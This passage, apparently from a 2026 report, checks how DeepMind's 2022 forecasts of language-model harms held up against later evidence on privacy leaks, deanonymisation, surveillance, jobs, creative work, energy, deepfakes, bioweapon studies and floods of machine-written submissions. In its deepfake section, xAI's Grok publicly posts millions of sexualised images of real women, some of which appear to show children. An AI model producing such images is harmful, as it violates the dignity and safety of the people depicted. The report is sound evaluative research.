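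A test in 2026 showed that this worry is reasonable. Between July and November, the security researcher HD Moore and his team sent about two million prompts to AI services, each containing a fake secret such as a password or a key to an empty cloud account. They sent each secret once, to a single provider, so any attempt to use it would reveal where it had leaked. Strangers used some of the keys, according to *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026). *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reported that intruders had broken into three providers without the companies noticing, and that some resellers of AI access had kept copies of customers' prompts.

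Users have also published their own chats by accident. In July 2025 *Fast Company* found nearly 4,500 ChatGPT conversations in Google's search results, some of them about mental health and relationships. The users had created a link to share the chat and ticked a box that made it discoverable. OpenAI removed the option within days. In August *Forbes* found more than 370,000 conversations with xAI's Grok in search results. Grok's users had only pressed a "share" button and were not warned that search engines could find the chats.

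Other leaks were the companies' fault. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found an open database belonging to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, with more than a million lines of records that included chat histories. In October 2026 researchers found 17.6 million unprotected files from 302.ai, a service that provides access to various AI tools. They included over 144,000 chat logs with personal information, though nobody has confirmed that criminals got to them, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026). Such carelessness seems to be common. A VPN company found 36,769 AI systems exposed on the internet, of which only 2% had a basic login check, as Paganini (2026) reported in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*. The company sells privacy products, so it has an interest in the result. (AI agents have also left sensitive company data in the open, a problem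 for a later section.)

Even secure chat logs can reach people the user did not expect. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Know Your Secrets* (2026) describes how employers may be able to read chats in workplace tools and how courts can demand them. In November 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to give *The New York Times* and other publishers 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations for their copyright case.

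Most of these cases document the leak but not its effect on the people concerned. Still, a single chat log can contain a person's medical worries, legal troubles and unfinished work, whereas the details extracted from GPT-2 were mostly contact information that was already online.

### Inferring traits and identities

In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich ran the first strong test of whether language models can infer private information. They gave models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for personal details such as location, income and sex. GPT-4's first guess matched the answers of human investigators about 85% of the time, at roughly a hundredth of the cost. For example, one user's complaint about waiting for a "hook turn", an unusual traffic manoeuvre, pointed to Melbourne.

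Later work moved from inferring people's traits to identifying them by name. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent with web search a summary of someone's posts or interview and asked it to identify the person. In the tests on the forums Hacker News and Reddit, they used people whose identities they already knew and first removed names, links and usernames.

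| Material | People correctly identified | Share of the agent's answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Hacker News profiles | 226 of 338 (67%) | 90% |
| Two smaller sets of Reddit profiles | 25% to 52% | 72% to 90% |
| Partly redacted interviews with scientists | 9 of 33 (27%) | 82% |

Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. A skilled investigator could have used the same clues, but might have needed hours. In another test, the researchers searched for 987 LinkedIn users among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. With 99% of the matches correct, their method found 45% of the users, compared with 0.1% for an older method that didn't use language models. People who post more are easier to find. When the team split each Reddit user's film discussions into two profiles, they matched the profiles for 3% of people who had mentioned one film in both, and for 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

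The Hacker News users had originally linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so they were probably much easier to identify than people who try to stay anonymous. The agent named the wrong person for 25 of the 338 profiles, or about 7%, and Lermen and colleagues argue that wrong guesses should be about as frequent for ordinary accounts. If the agent could identify only 10% of ordinary users, then out of 1,000 accounts it would name 100 people correctly and about 70 wrongly, so about two in five of the names it gave would be wrong. Weidinger and colleagues had warned that false inferences can also do harm if people believe them.

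Models can also infer where a photograph was taken, although the forecast did not cover images. In 2025 Weidi Luo and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3 model on 50 photographs, and it located 60% of them to within a mile.

Developers can discourage models from inferring some private information. In a Microsoft test described in *Unmitigated?*, a model inferred personal traits from users' voices in 27% of prompts, but in only 0.4% after the company instructed it not to. Such instructions protect people from a well-meaning company's product, but not from someone who writes their own instructions or runs their own model.

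### Surveillance and censorship

Language models can clearly make surveillance cheaper. An analyst who reads 200 social media posts an hour would need 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work, to read a million posts. At an average of 100 tokens per post, a cheap model that costs $0.10 per million tokens could process them all for $10. It is harder to establish how much states use models this way.

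Some evidence comes from AI companies monitoring their own users. In February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to write sales pitches and fix code for a social media monitoring tool. According to the sales pitches, the tool sent reports on protests in Western countries to Chinese security services. The tool seemed to run on other models, including Meta's Llama. In October 2025 OpenAI described a user, probably connected to the Chinese government, who wanted help planning a system to track Uyghurs by comparing their travel bookings with police records. OpenAI could not see whether anyone carried out these plans.

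Journalists and outside researchers have found more direct evidence. In March 2025 *TechCrunch* reported on a Chinese dataset that someone had left in an open database. It contained 133,000 items, including complaints about corrupt police and jokes about politicians, along with instructions for a language model to flag sensitive content. Nobody established who had built the system. The same month *The Guardian* and its partners reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit had trained a language model on intercepted Palestinian communications, though it was unclear whether the unit had started using it. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute concluded in December 2025 that China was developing models for minority languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan, partly to monitor their speakers.

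Models also censor their own answers, which the 2022 forecast did not describe. In a study published in 2026, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and American models 145 politically sensitive questions about China. DeepSeek's model refused to answer 36% of the time, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused less than 3% of the time. China requires public chatbots to follow its political rules, so this censorship affects everyone who uses one there.

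There is good evidence that several states have started building surveillance tools based on language models. There is very little evidence on how many people these tools monitor, or whether they work better than the keyword filters and human censors that states already had. Intelligence agencies keep such details secret, and companies can't see what governments do with downloaded models.

### Why the labels were a poor guide

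Harms were more likely to be labelled "observed" if researchers could demonstrate them without any users. Carlini and colleagues could extract text from GPT-2 on their own computers, but nobody could demonstrate a leak of millions of chatbot conversations until people were having them.

The label also affected which solutions Weidinger and colleagues proposed. For memorisation, they suggested differential privacy, a training method that limits how much the model can reveal about any one person's data. This method still makes models less capable. VaultGemma, which Google trained this way and released in 2025, was about as capable as ordinary models from five years earlier. Even perfect differential privacy would not have stopped a user from publishing a chat or a company from leaving its storage unprotected.

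The taxonomy did not consider that companies might fail to keep people's chatbot conversations private. This is partly understandable, because the taxonomy was about language models and unprotected databases are an old problem that affects every online service. But it did predict that companies would exploit what people confided in chatbots, for instance by recommending addictive products, and Meta began using people's conversations with its AI to personalise adverts in December 2025.

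### Verdicts

**The forecasts overestimated leaks of memorised data.** Models do memorise personal details, as predicted, but outside the laboratory this has caused little documented harm. Safeguards in commercial chatbots may have helped, but they can't be the whole explanation, because few people have reported harm from downloadable models that lack them. The risk would grow if companies trained models on medical records or private messages.

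**The forecasts underestimated leaks of users' conversations.** The 2022 paper included a paragraph on people confiding in chatbots but did not discuss what would happen if those conversations leaked. Since 2023, such leaks have exposed hundreds of thousands of chats. The record so far suggests that few of the people affected suffered serious consequences, which would make the error smaller.

**It is too early to judge the harm from models inferring private information.** Staab and colleagues confirmed within about a year that the forecast was right about what models would be able to do. But nearly all the evidence comes from researchers. The lack of known victims is only weakly reassuring, because people whose identity was exposed would rarely learn that a model was responsible.

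**It is also too early to judge the forecast about surveillance and censorship.** States began building such systems within about three years, which fits the "anticipated" label. The leaked Chinese dataset closely matches the predicted mechanism, but the scale of these systems is unknown. The most helpful evidence would be procurement records or leaked files showing how many people a system had flagged and what happened to them.

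## Jobs, creative work and energy use

The last of DeepMind's six risk areas covers environmental and socioeconomic harms, which almost never appear in incident databases. The MIT AI Risk Repository's tracker shows at most three such incidents in any year. People don't file incident reports when a company stops hiring trainees, so checking these forecasts requires payroll records, surveys and electricity statistics.

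### Layoffs and total employment

In 2022 Weidinger and colleagues expected language models to take over some paid tasks, such as answering customers' questions. They thought widespread unemployment was relatively unlikely in the short to medium term, based on research on industrial robots. They worried more that AI would create a few highly paid jobs in technology and many low-paid ones, such as content moderation. They also feared that people working alongside models would face a faster pace of work, less autonomy and more monotonous tasks.

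The 2021–2022 forecasts have so far been right not to predict mass unemployment. Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab and Brookings found that the mix of occupations in the United States stayed broadly stable for 33 months after ChatGPT came out, according to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. That is about 5,000 a month, while American employers lay off or dismiss around 1.7 million people in an ordinary month.

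Announced job cuts blamed on AI reached a record 38,579 in May 2026 but fell to 1,265 in October. This count leaves out jobs lost when companies don't replace people who leave, and it may include cuts by companies that used AI as an excuse. Goldman used a model to estimate a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries. It expects a larger wave of layoffs later, according to *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

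AI has also created construction jobs, which the forecast did not mention. Goldman estimates that construction linked to data centers has added 319,000 jobs since 2022, relative to the normal trend. These jobs will end when the buildings are finished.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The strongest sign of harm is among people starting their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from ADP, which handles payroll for about one in six American workers. They ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could in principle speed up. After controlling for changes that affected a whole firm, they found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 16% in the most exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones.

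Their update, *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses a simpler measure of the gap, which rose from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. Between November 2022 and June 2026, young people's employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others, which left it about 19% lower in the exposed occupations relative to the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The 19% is not the share of these workers who lost their jobs. Employers mostly hired fewer young people and did not dismiss more of them. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

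Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found no such effect in Denmark. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including accounting, journalism and software development. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, then compared people who had adopted chatbots with similar people who had not, before and after ChatGPT's release. The average effect on both pay and hours was close to zero, and they could rule out average effects larger than 2%.

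Two other studies used American government data. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) measured how far young workers had fallen behind older ones in exposed jobs. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) looked at unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25.

| Data | What the researchers compared | Result |
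|---|---|---|
| US payroll records, to June 2026 | Employment at ages 22–25 in more and less exposed occupations | 19% gap |
| Danish surveys and official records, to December 2024 | Pay and hours of chatbot users and non-users | No effect above 2% |
| US employment records by industry, to late 2025 | Ages 22–24 with ages 35–44, in exposed and other industries | 16% relative decline |
| US household survey, to September 2026 | Ages 22–25 with ages 30–49, in exposed and other occupations | 12% relative decline, or 2% with a different weighting |
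| US household survey, summer 2026 | Graduates' unemployment with earlier summers and other groups | No significant rise |

### Why the studies disagree

Some of the findings only seem to conflict, because the studies measure different things. A company can hire fewer trainees without changing the pay or hours of its existing staff. The Danish data also stop at the end of 2024, and the American gap has widened since then.

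Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline in young people's employment in exposed Danish occupations, but it was no steeper at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots. If chatbots were replacing trainees, the decline should be concentrated there. This is the best evidence against AI being the cause, though it isn't conclusive. An employer that has not yet adopted chatbots may stop hiring trainees because it expects to adopt them, or because its clients now do the work themselves with AI. In the United States, Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger found slower junior hiring at firms that adopted AI, but they inferred adoption from job adverts, which may be a poor guide to who uses a chatbot.

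Another possibility is that something else hurt young workers. Meng and Chen compared four groups:

R = log(young exposed / young other) − log(older exposed / older other)

Each term is a number of workers, so R falls when the number of young people in exposed jobs falls and the number of older people doesn't. In the industry data, R fell by 0.178, a relative decline of about 16%. But it also fell by 0.168 around the 2001 recession and by 0.193 around the 2008–09 recession, long before ChatGPT, so young people in these industries may suffer in any downturn. However, exposed industries also shed older workers in the earlier recessions, which they did not clearly do in the recent episode.

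The timing raises a similar doubt. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a study that found a drop in early-career hiring immediately after ChatGPT's release, when few companies could have reorganised their work around it. Some of that drop may have begun earlier. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap they found, and they acknowledge that it shrinks when they account for education and is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys.

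Fairlie and Wu's result is reassuring but limited. They found no significant increase in 2026 even when they also counted graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking. But a graduate who wanted to be a programmer and is working in a café would not count as unemployed.

AI probably explains part of the decline in young workers' employment in occupations exposed to it, but nobody can yet say how much. Only a quarter of American workplaces reported using AI in late 2026, so most of any effect may still be to come.

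### Inequality and the quality of work

The forecast about inequality has mixed support. Within an occupation, language models can narrow the productivity gap between workers. In a 2025 paper, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer service agents and found that an AI assistant helped them solve 15% more problems per hour on average, with the largest gains among novices.

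The gap between groups of workers may be growing. An updated version of *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) reports that the number of workers under 30 fell by about 9% between early 2023 and early 2026 in the occupations whose exposure to AI had risen most. The fall was about 15% for young workers without a bachelor's degree. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that workers displaced from exposed jobs take about five weeks longer to find a new one, and that those aged 35 and over do worst.

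Weidinger and colleagues gave customer service as an example of work that might get worse, with more monitoring of a model's output and less human connection. The agents in the 2025 study fared better than that, as customers were more polite to them and asked for a manager less often. The prediction fits freelancers better. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) describes freelancers moving from doing the work to checking a model's output, and argues that they lose skills as a result.

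There is also some evidence of longer hours. People who use AI on the job work 90 minutes more a day than those who don't, according to a report by the software company ActivTrak cited by Wilkins (2026) in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*. But this may be because people with too much to do are more likely to turn to AI.

### Writers, translators and illustrators

The forecast about creative work, more specific than most, was that a model might produce a credible substitute for an artist's work without copying any of it, so the artist would lose income and have no claim under copyright law. The evidence in 2022 was that GPT-2 had written stories in the style of Neil Gaiman and poems in the style of Maya Angelou.

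Models have since become good enough to compete with human writers. In a 2025 experiment, Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon asked trained writers and AI models to imitate 50 well-known authors, then had readers choose between the results without knowing which was which. Expert readers strongly preferred the human versions when the models had only instructions and examples. They preferred the AI versions after the researchers trained a model further on an author's complete works, at a typical cost of $81 per author.

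Freelance platforms provide the best evidence on income, because they record every job. Ozge Demirci and colleagues found that posts for writing and coding work fell by 21% within eight months of ChatGPT's release, relative to work that is harder to automate. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) notes that posts for image creation fell by 17% after image generators arrived. Xiang Hui and colleagues followed individual freelancers on Upwork. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), writers got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less. Highly rated freelancers fared no better than others. Studies covered in *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) found that translators' earnings fell as well.

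Most of this work was probably routine writing for businesses, with no personal style to imitate. The evidence on authors and artists is weaker because it comes from surveys. The European Writers' Council's *SoA Survey UK* (2024) reports that 36% of translators and 26% of illustrators who responded to a January 2024 survey by Britain's Society of Authors said they had already lost work to generative AI. The survey went to 12,500 members and other authors, but fewer than 800 people answered, and those who had lost work had more reason to reply.

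The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* reports a later survey in which 39% of British novelists said AI had already reduced their income. Part of the loss came from side jobs such as copywriting, which many novelists depend on. iAfrica reports that some also found imitations of their books on sale, including titles published under the novelists' names. These sales are closer to fraud than to the lawful imitation described in the forecast.

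### Copyright lawsuits

Copyright infringement, which Weidinger and colleagues treated as a separate matter, has involved much larger sums than any dispute about style. Authors sued Anthropic in 2024 for training its models on pirated books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that AI companies may train on books they have bought legally, but he did not allow them to keep libraries of pirated ones, according to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026). In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book. A judge gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026, according to Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), though Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that several people have appealed.

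The settlement concerns how Anthropic got the books, so it does not compensate authors when a model imitates their style. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court considered a harm closer to the forecast in *Kadrey v. Meta*. He decided for Meta because the plaintiffs had brought too little evidence, but he suggested that training could be unlawful if it lets a model flood the market with competing works, even if those works copy nothing. Alsup had dismissed that argument, comparing it to a complaint that teaching children to write well would create competition for authors. If other courts follow Chhabria, copyright law would cover part of the harm that DeepMind's researchers thought it could not cover.

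A. Feder Cooper and colleagues found in 2025 that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of some books, including the first Harry Potter novel. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorised the lyrics of nine German songs.

US law on AI training remains unsettled, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026). On 29 September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against Ross Intelligence, a defunct company that had used Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to build a competing search tool. The Authors Alliance criticises the decision in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026). The court stressed that the case was not about generative AI, but lawyers expect others to test how far its reasoning extends, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The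 main case against OpenAI, in New York, was still undecided when the Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights-holders, filed a brief in October.

### Energy per question and per year

The environmental risk was the only one in this group that the 2022 paper labelled "observed". Most of the evidence at the time concerned training, but Weidinger and colleagues expected that operating language models would eventually use more energy than training them. They also warned of Jevons' paradox, in which making a technology more efficient increases its use so much that total consumption rises.

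Companies have since published figures for single questions. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours (Wh), without explaining how the company had worked this out. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini app uses 0.24 Wh and about five drops of water. OpenAI was handling around 2.5 billion prompts a day in mid-2025, so ChatGPT's yearly total would be:

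0.34 Wh × 2.5 billion × 365 ≈ 310 billion Wh, or 310 gigawatt-hours

ChatGPT use consumes about as much electricity as 30,000 American homes. At that rate, it would take a day and a half to match the estimated 1.3 gigawatt-hours used to train GPT-3.

The total could be much higher, because a median doesn't show how much energy the most demanding prompts use. Nidhal Jegham and colleagues estimated that a long prompt to OpenAI's o3 model could use more than 33 Wh. If one prompt in 100 used that much and the rest used 0.24 Wh, the long prompts would use more energy than all the others combined. Agents that work on a task for hours use even more.

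It is less certain that operation uses more energy than training across a whole company. Google's researchers found that operation took about 60% of the company's machine learning energy between 2019 and 2021. But the research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024, and about $2 billion on running its models for users. The forecast is right about a popular finished model, but a company that keeps training new models may use more energy on development than on operation.

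The warning that efficiency gains might not reduce total energy use has held up better. Google said the energy for a median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025. Over roughly the same period, the number of tokens its products processed each month grew about 50-fold. If both figures applied to the same products, total energy use would have risen by about half (50 / 33 ≈ 1.5). The figures don't cover exactly the same products, but Google's data centers used 27% more electricity in 2024 than in 2023. Some of that growth would have happened without the efficiency gains, so it doesn't prove Jevons' paradox.

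### Data centers and electricity bills

The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that the world's data centers used 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, about 1.5% of the global total. It expected them to use about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030, with AI as the main cause of the growth. ChatGPT's 310 gigawatt-hours are less than 0.1% of the data centers' 2024 total. Data centers also store files, stream video, train models and generate images, so only part of their electricity use is relevant to a forecast about operating language models.

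Data centers use a small share of the world's electricity but can use a large share of one region's. The grid operator PJM serves about 67 million people in the eastern United States and holds auctions that pay power plants to be available. Its independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion auction cost for 2025–26 to existing and expected data centers. Customers pay these costs through their bills. In January 2026 the White House and several governors urged PJM to make technology companies pay for new power plants, and Microsoft promised to cover the full cost of its data centers' electricity.

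New demand from data centers can lower electricity bills where the grid has spare capacity and raise them where it doesn't, as in PJM's region. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that US states where demand grew most between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price rises, because more customers shared the fixed costs of the grid. The 2022 paper discussed emissions, water and raw materials, but not how a data center might affect its neighbors' electricity bills.

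### Unequal access

Weidinger and colleagues also expected poorer and more remote people to miss out on the benefits of language models, because they lack fast internet, suitable devices or skills, or speak a language that the models handle badly. This could make rich people richer and widen inequality.

Access to generative AI is unequal. Microsoft estimated that 24.7% of working-age people in the "Global North" used it in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1% in the "Global South". The gap had grown from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points in six months. About 2.2 billion people were still offline in 2025, according to the International Telecommunication Union. But wealth doesn't fully explain the differences in use, since Microsoft estimated use at 64% in the United Arab Emirates and 28% in the United States.

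OpenAI's data seem to conflict with this. By May 2025, ChatGPT use was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest. Both findings can be true, because fast growth from a low base adds few people. For example, 40% growth from 1% of the population adds 0.4 percentage points, while 10% growth from 30% adds 3 points.

Using a chatbot also doesn't guarantee a share of the economic benefit. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* is based on interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh who rely on generative AI for their work. Clients in richer countries can use the same tools instead of hiring them.

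### Verdicts

**The forecast about jobs was right that mass unemployment was unlikely, but it is too early to judge the rest of it.** Young workers, whom the forecast did not single out, have fared worse in occupations exposed to AI, though researchers disagree about the cause. Researchers would learn more from records of which employers adopted AI, when they did so and whom they stopped hiring than from another comparison of occupations.

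**The forecasts underestimated the harm to creative work.** They covered it in one paragraph as an "anticipated" risk, but freelance writers were losing income within months of ChatGPT's release. Models did replace human work without copying it, but mostly in routine work and less by imitating individual artists. The underestimate was moderate, since the measured losses in earnings are small and the larger reported losses come from surveys.

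**The energy forecast was about right.** As predicted, electricity use has grown with the number of users despite large gains in efficiency. The paper gave the risk a full entry but left out the effect on electricity bills, which has become one of the main public complaints about data centers.

**The forecast of unequal access was also about right.** Use of language models is lower where fewer people are online, and the gap was apparent within three years. Free chatbots have still reached many people in poorer countries. It is not yet possible to tell whether unequal access has made incomes more unequal.

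## Harms the forecasts left out of scope

Some of the worst harms since 2022 are missing from the list that Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind compiled. They knowingly excluded some of these, such as harms from image generators, and other researchers of the time forecast several of the excluded harms. At least one harm seems to have been missing from every list. Harms that a forecast knowingly left out of scope should be scored differently from harms it failed to anticipate.

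### Early warnings about sexual deepfakes

The word "deepfake" comes from a Reddit user who in 2017 began posting pornographic videos with actresses' faces swapped in. Two years later the security company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online, 96% of them pornographic. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron had already warned that people would use such videos to humiliate and blackmail others.

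In 2021 DeepMind left out systems that combine text with images and referred readers to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). That report's section on misuse, by Antoine Bosselut, Shelby Grossman and Ben Newman, describes Rana Ayyub, an Indian investigative journalist who left public life for months after someone put her face into a pornographic video. A convincing fake still took a skilled person several hours to make. The three authors expected new models to reduce the cost and skill required, and to make personalised fakes that would help extortionists.

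Their section does not mention child sexual abuse material, but American lawmakers were already worried about computer-generated versions by 1996, when Congress banned images that merely appeared to show children in sexual situations. The Supreme Court struck down that ban in 2002, partly because making such an image need not involve a real child. That reasoning is weaker now that anyone can turn a real child's photograph into a sexual image.

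### Synthetic child abuse material

The best regular figures come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and gets it removed. In 2025 its analysts identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of such abuse, 14% more than in 2024 (IWF, *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse*, 2026).

The overall rise was modest, but the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026) reports that videos went from 13 to 3,440. Still images therefore seem to have fallen by about a third in 2025, before rising sharply in 2026. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports 6,310 images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. The 40% figure understates the increase because it compares six months with twelve. The monthly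 rate was 2.8 times as high as in 2025.

About 65% of the AI-generated child sexual abuse videos fell into the most serious category under UK law, compared with 43% of other videos, according to *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online* (Jacques, 2026). Girls appeared in 98% of the 2026 images for which analysts recorded age and gender.

AI probably still accounts for a small part of the child sexual abuse material online. The Internet Watch Foundation confirmed 312,030 reports of such material in 2025, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026). One report can cover a web page with many images, so AI's exact share can't be calculated from the number of reports.

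The number of reports also depends on who is searching for the material. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports, received 67,000 reports involving generative AI in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. Most of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had found abuse images in material it was collecting to train its models. Those reports are weak evidence of how much new material offenders were generating.

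In the first half of 2026, British children made 420 reports of sexual images of themselves that they believed someone had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) cautions that some of these images may have been made with ordinary editing software. Atherton's 2026 batch of incidents includes cases in Texas and Tasmania in which students reportedly made fake sexual images of their classmates.

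### The Grok images of January 2026

Most people who wanted to make such images used to need a specialist app. From late December 2025, users of X could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok posted the result publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group counted swimwear and underwear as sexualised, so most of these images would not meet the IWF's standard. The estimate for children is based on only about 100 images in the sample.

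Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and Britain's media regulator opened an investigation. xAI limited image generation on X to paying users and then restricted edits that put real people in revealing clothing. These measures did not end the misuse. Atherton lists a case from 30 January in which users reportedly asked Grok to uncover the faces of women and children in photographs from the Jeffrey Epstein files.

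This episode was easy to foresee. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the tools people use to make intimate images without consent, cites a May 2025 news article reporting that Grok would undress women in public on X. xAI therefore had seven months' warning, and that warning was more specific than any taxonomy could give.

Bosselut and his co-authors expected most people who misused these models to rely on large companies' systems, because training a model is expensive. Companies could then watch for misuse. People who misused Grok did rely on a company's system, but the company did not act in time. Many other cases don't fit the forecast. When Li and colleagues could identify the tool behind a fake nude, the tool was built from an openly available model such as Stable Diffusion. People can download such a model instead of training one or relying on a company's system.

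### New laws

In May 2025 the United States passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026 platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Two of Atherton's entries concern cases under the act, including that of a New Jersey man who allegedly published hundreds of albums of deepfake pornography.

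Britain made it a crime in February 2026 to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent, even if nobody else sees it. It has also banned AI models made to generate child abuse material, punishable by up to five years in prison, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026). The European Union has moved more slowly. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) called for EU-wide criminal law in March 2026 and was still pressing for action that October, according to its *IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found* (2026).

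It is too early to tell whether these laws work. They give victims a way to get images removed and may deter people who use their own names, but they are hard to enforce against someone who runs a downloaded model at home.

### Biological and chemical weapons

None of the risks on DeepMind's list concerns biological or chemical weapons. The 2021 version mentions weapons, but its example is computer code for autonomous weapons. The gap is surprising because Weidinger and colleagues took the term "information hazard" from a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that includes the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen among its examples. They applied the term mainly to private data and to business and military secrets.

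They excluded capabilities several years away and may have thought such help was among them, but they did not say so. Others soon raised the subject. In March 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported that an AI system for drug discovery had proposed 40,000 potentially toxic molecules in under six hours. The system was not a language model, and designing a molecule is much easier than making it.

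By the end of 2023 these weapons were central to the safety rules of leading laboratories. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised stricter safeguards for any model that could significantly help someone trying to make one. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. This is weaker than evidence that the models would help.

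Controlled studies have given mixed results. In early 2024 the research organisation RAND found that teams planning a hypothetical attack did no better with a language model than with the internet alone. In a 2026 study, novices with access to later models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices without them.

In 2026, the research group Active Site published a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting harmless versions of relevant laboratory procedures. About 5% of those with language models (four people) completed the core tasks, compared with 7% of those with only the internet (five people). With so few completions, the trial could easily have missed a real difference in either direction. People with models got somewhat further on several individual tasks. The models dated from mid-2025, and newer ones may be better at guiding someone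 through practical work.

The public record contains no confirmed biological or chemical attack in which a language model gave meaningful help. This is reassuring but weak evidence about the risk of a rare event. If the chance of such an attack were 1% a year, three years without one would be 97% likely (0.99³). At 10% a year, three years without one would still be 73% likely (0.9³), so it is hard to tell from the record so far which rate is closer to the truth.

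The laboratories' 2023 warning is best treated as a separate forecast that nobody can score yet. Even a long period without an attack would be hard to interpret, because companies have spent heavily on preventing one. Better evidence would come from larger laboratory trials that include the newest models, and from observing whether downloadable models without safeguards lead to serious attempts at an attack.

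### Too much machine-written text

Li and colleagues found one harm in their 499 incidents that was missing from the literature they had reviewed. They called it "Overburdening ecosystems". It occurs when people send so much machine-written material to a place meant for human work, such as a magazine or a job portal, that the people who run it can't cope.

The main example is magazines that closed to submissions. By 20 February 2023, the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* had received about 700 genuine stories that month and 500 machine-written ones. Its editor, Neil Clarke, stopped accepting stories until March. Even at five minutes each, rejecting 500 stories would take about 42 hours. Clarke thought many of the senders were following online advice about making easy money. They weren't trying to deceive the public or ruin the magazine, and most of their stories were too poor to publish.

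The same thing has since happened to researchers and programmers:

- **Journals.** Tulsi Suchak and colleagues counted papers that used one large American health survey to link a single factor to a single disease. Journals published about four a year between 2014 and 2021, and 190 in the first ten months or so of 2024. The authors suspected that companies selling ready-made papers were using AI to write them.
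- **Preprints.** In October 2025 the preprint server that most computer scientists use stopped accepting review articles and position papers unless they had already passed peer review. Its moderators had been receiving hundreds a month, many of them little more than annotated lists of references.
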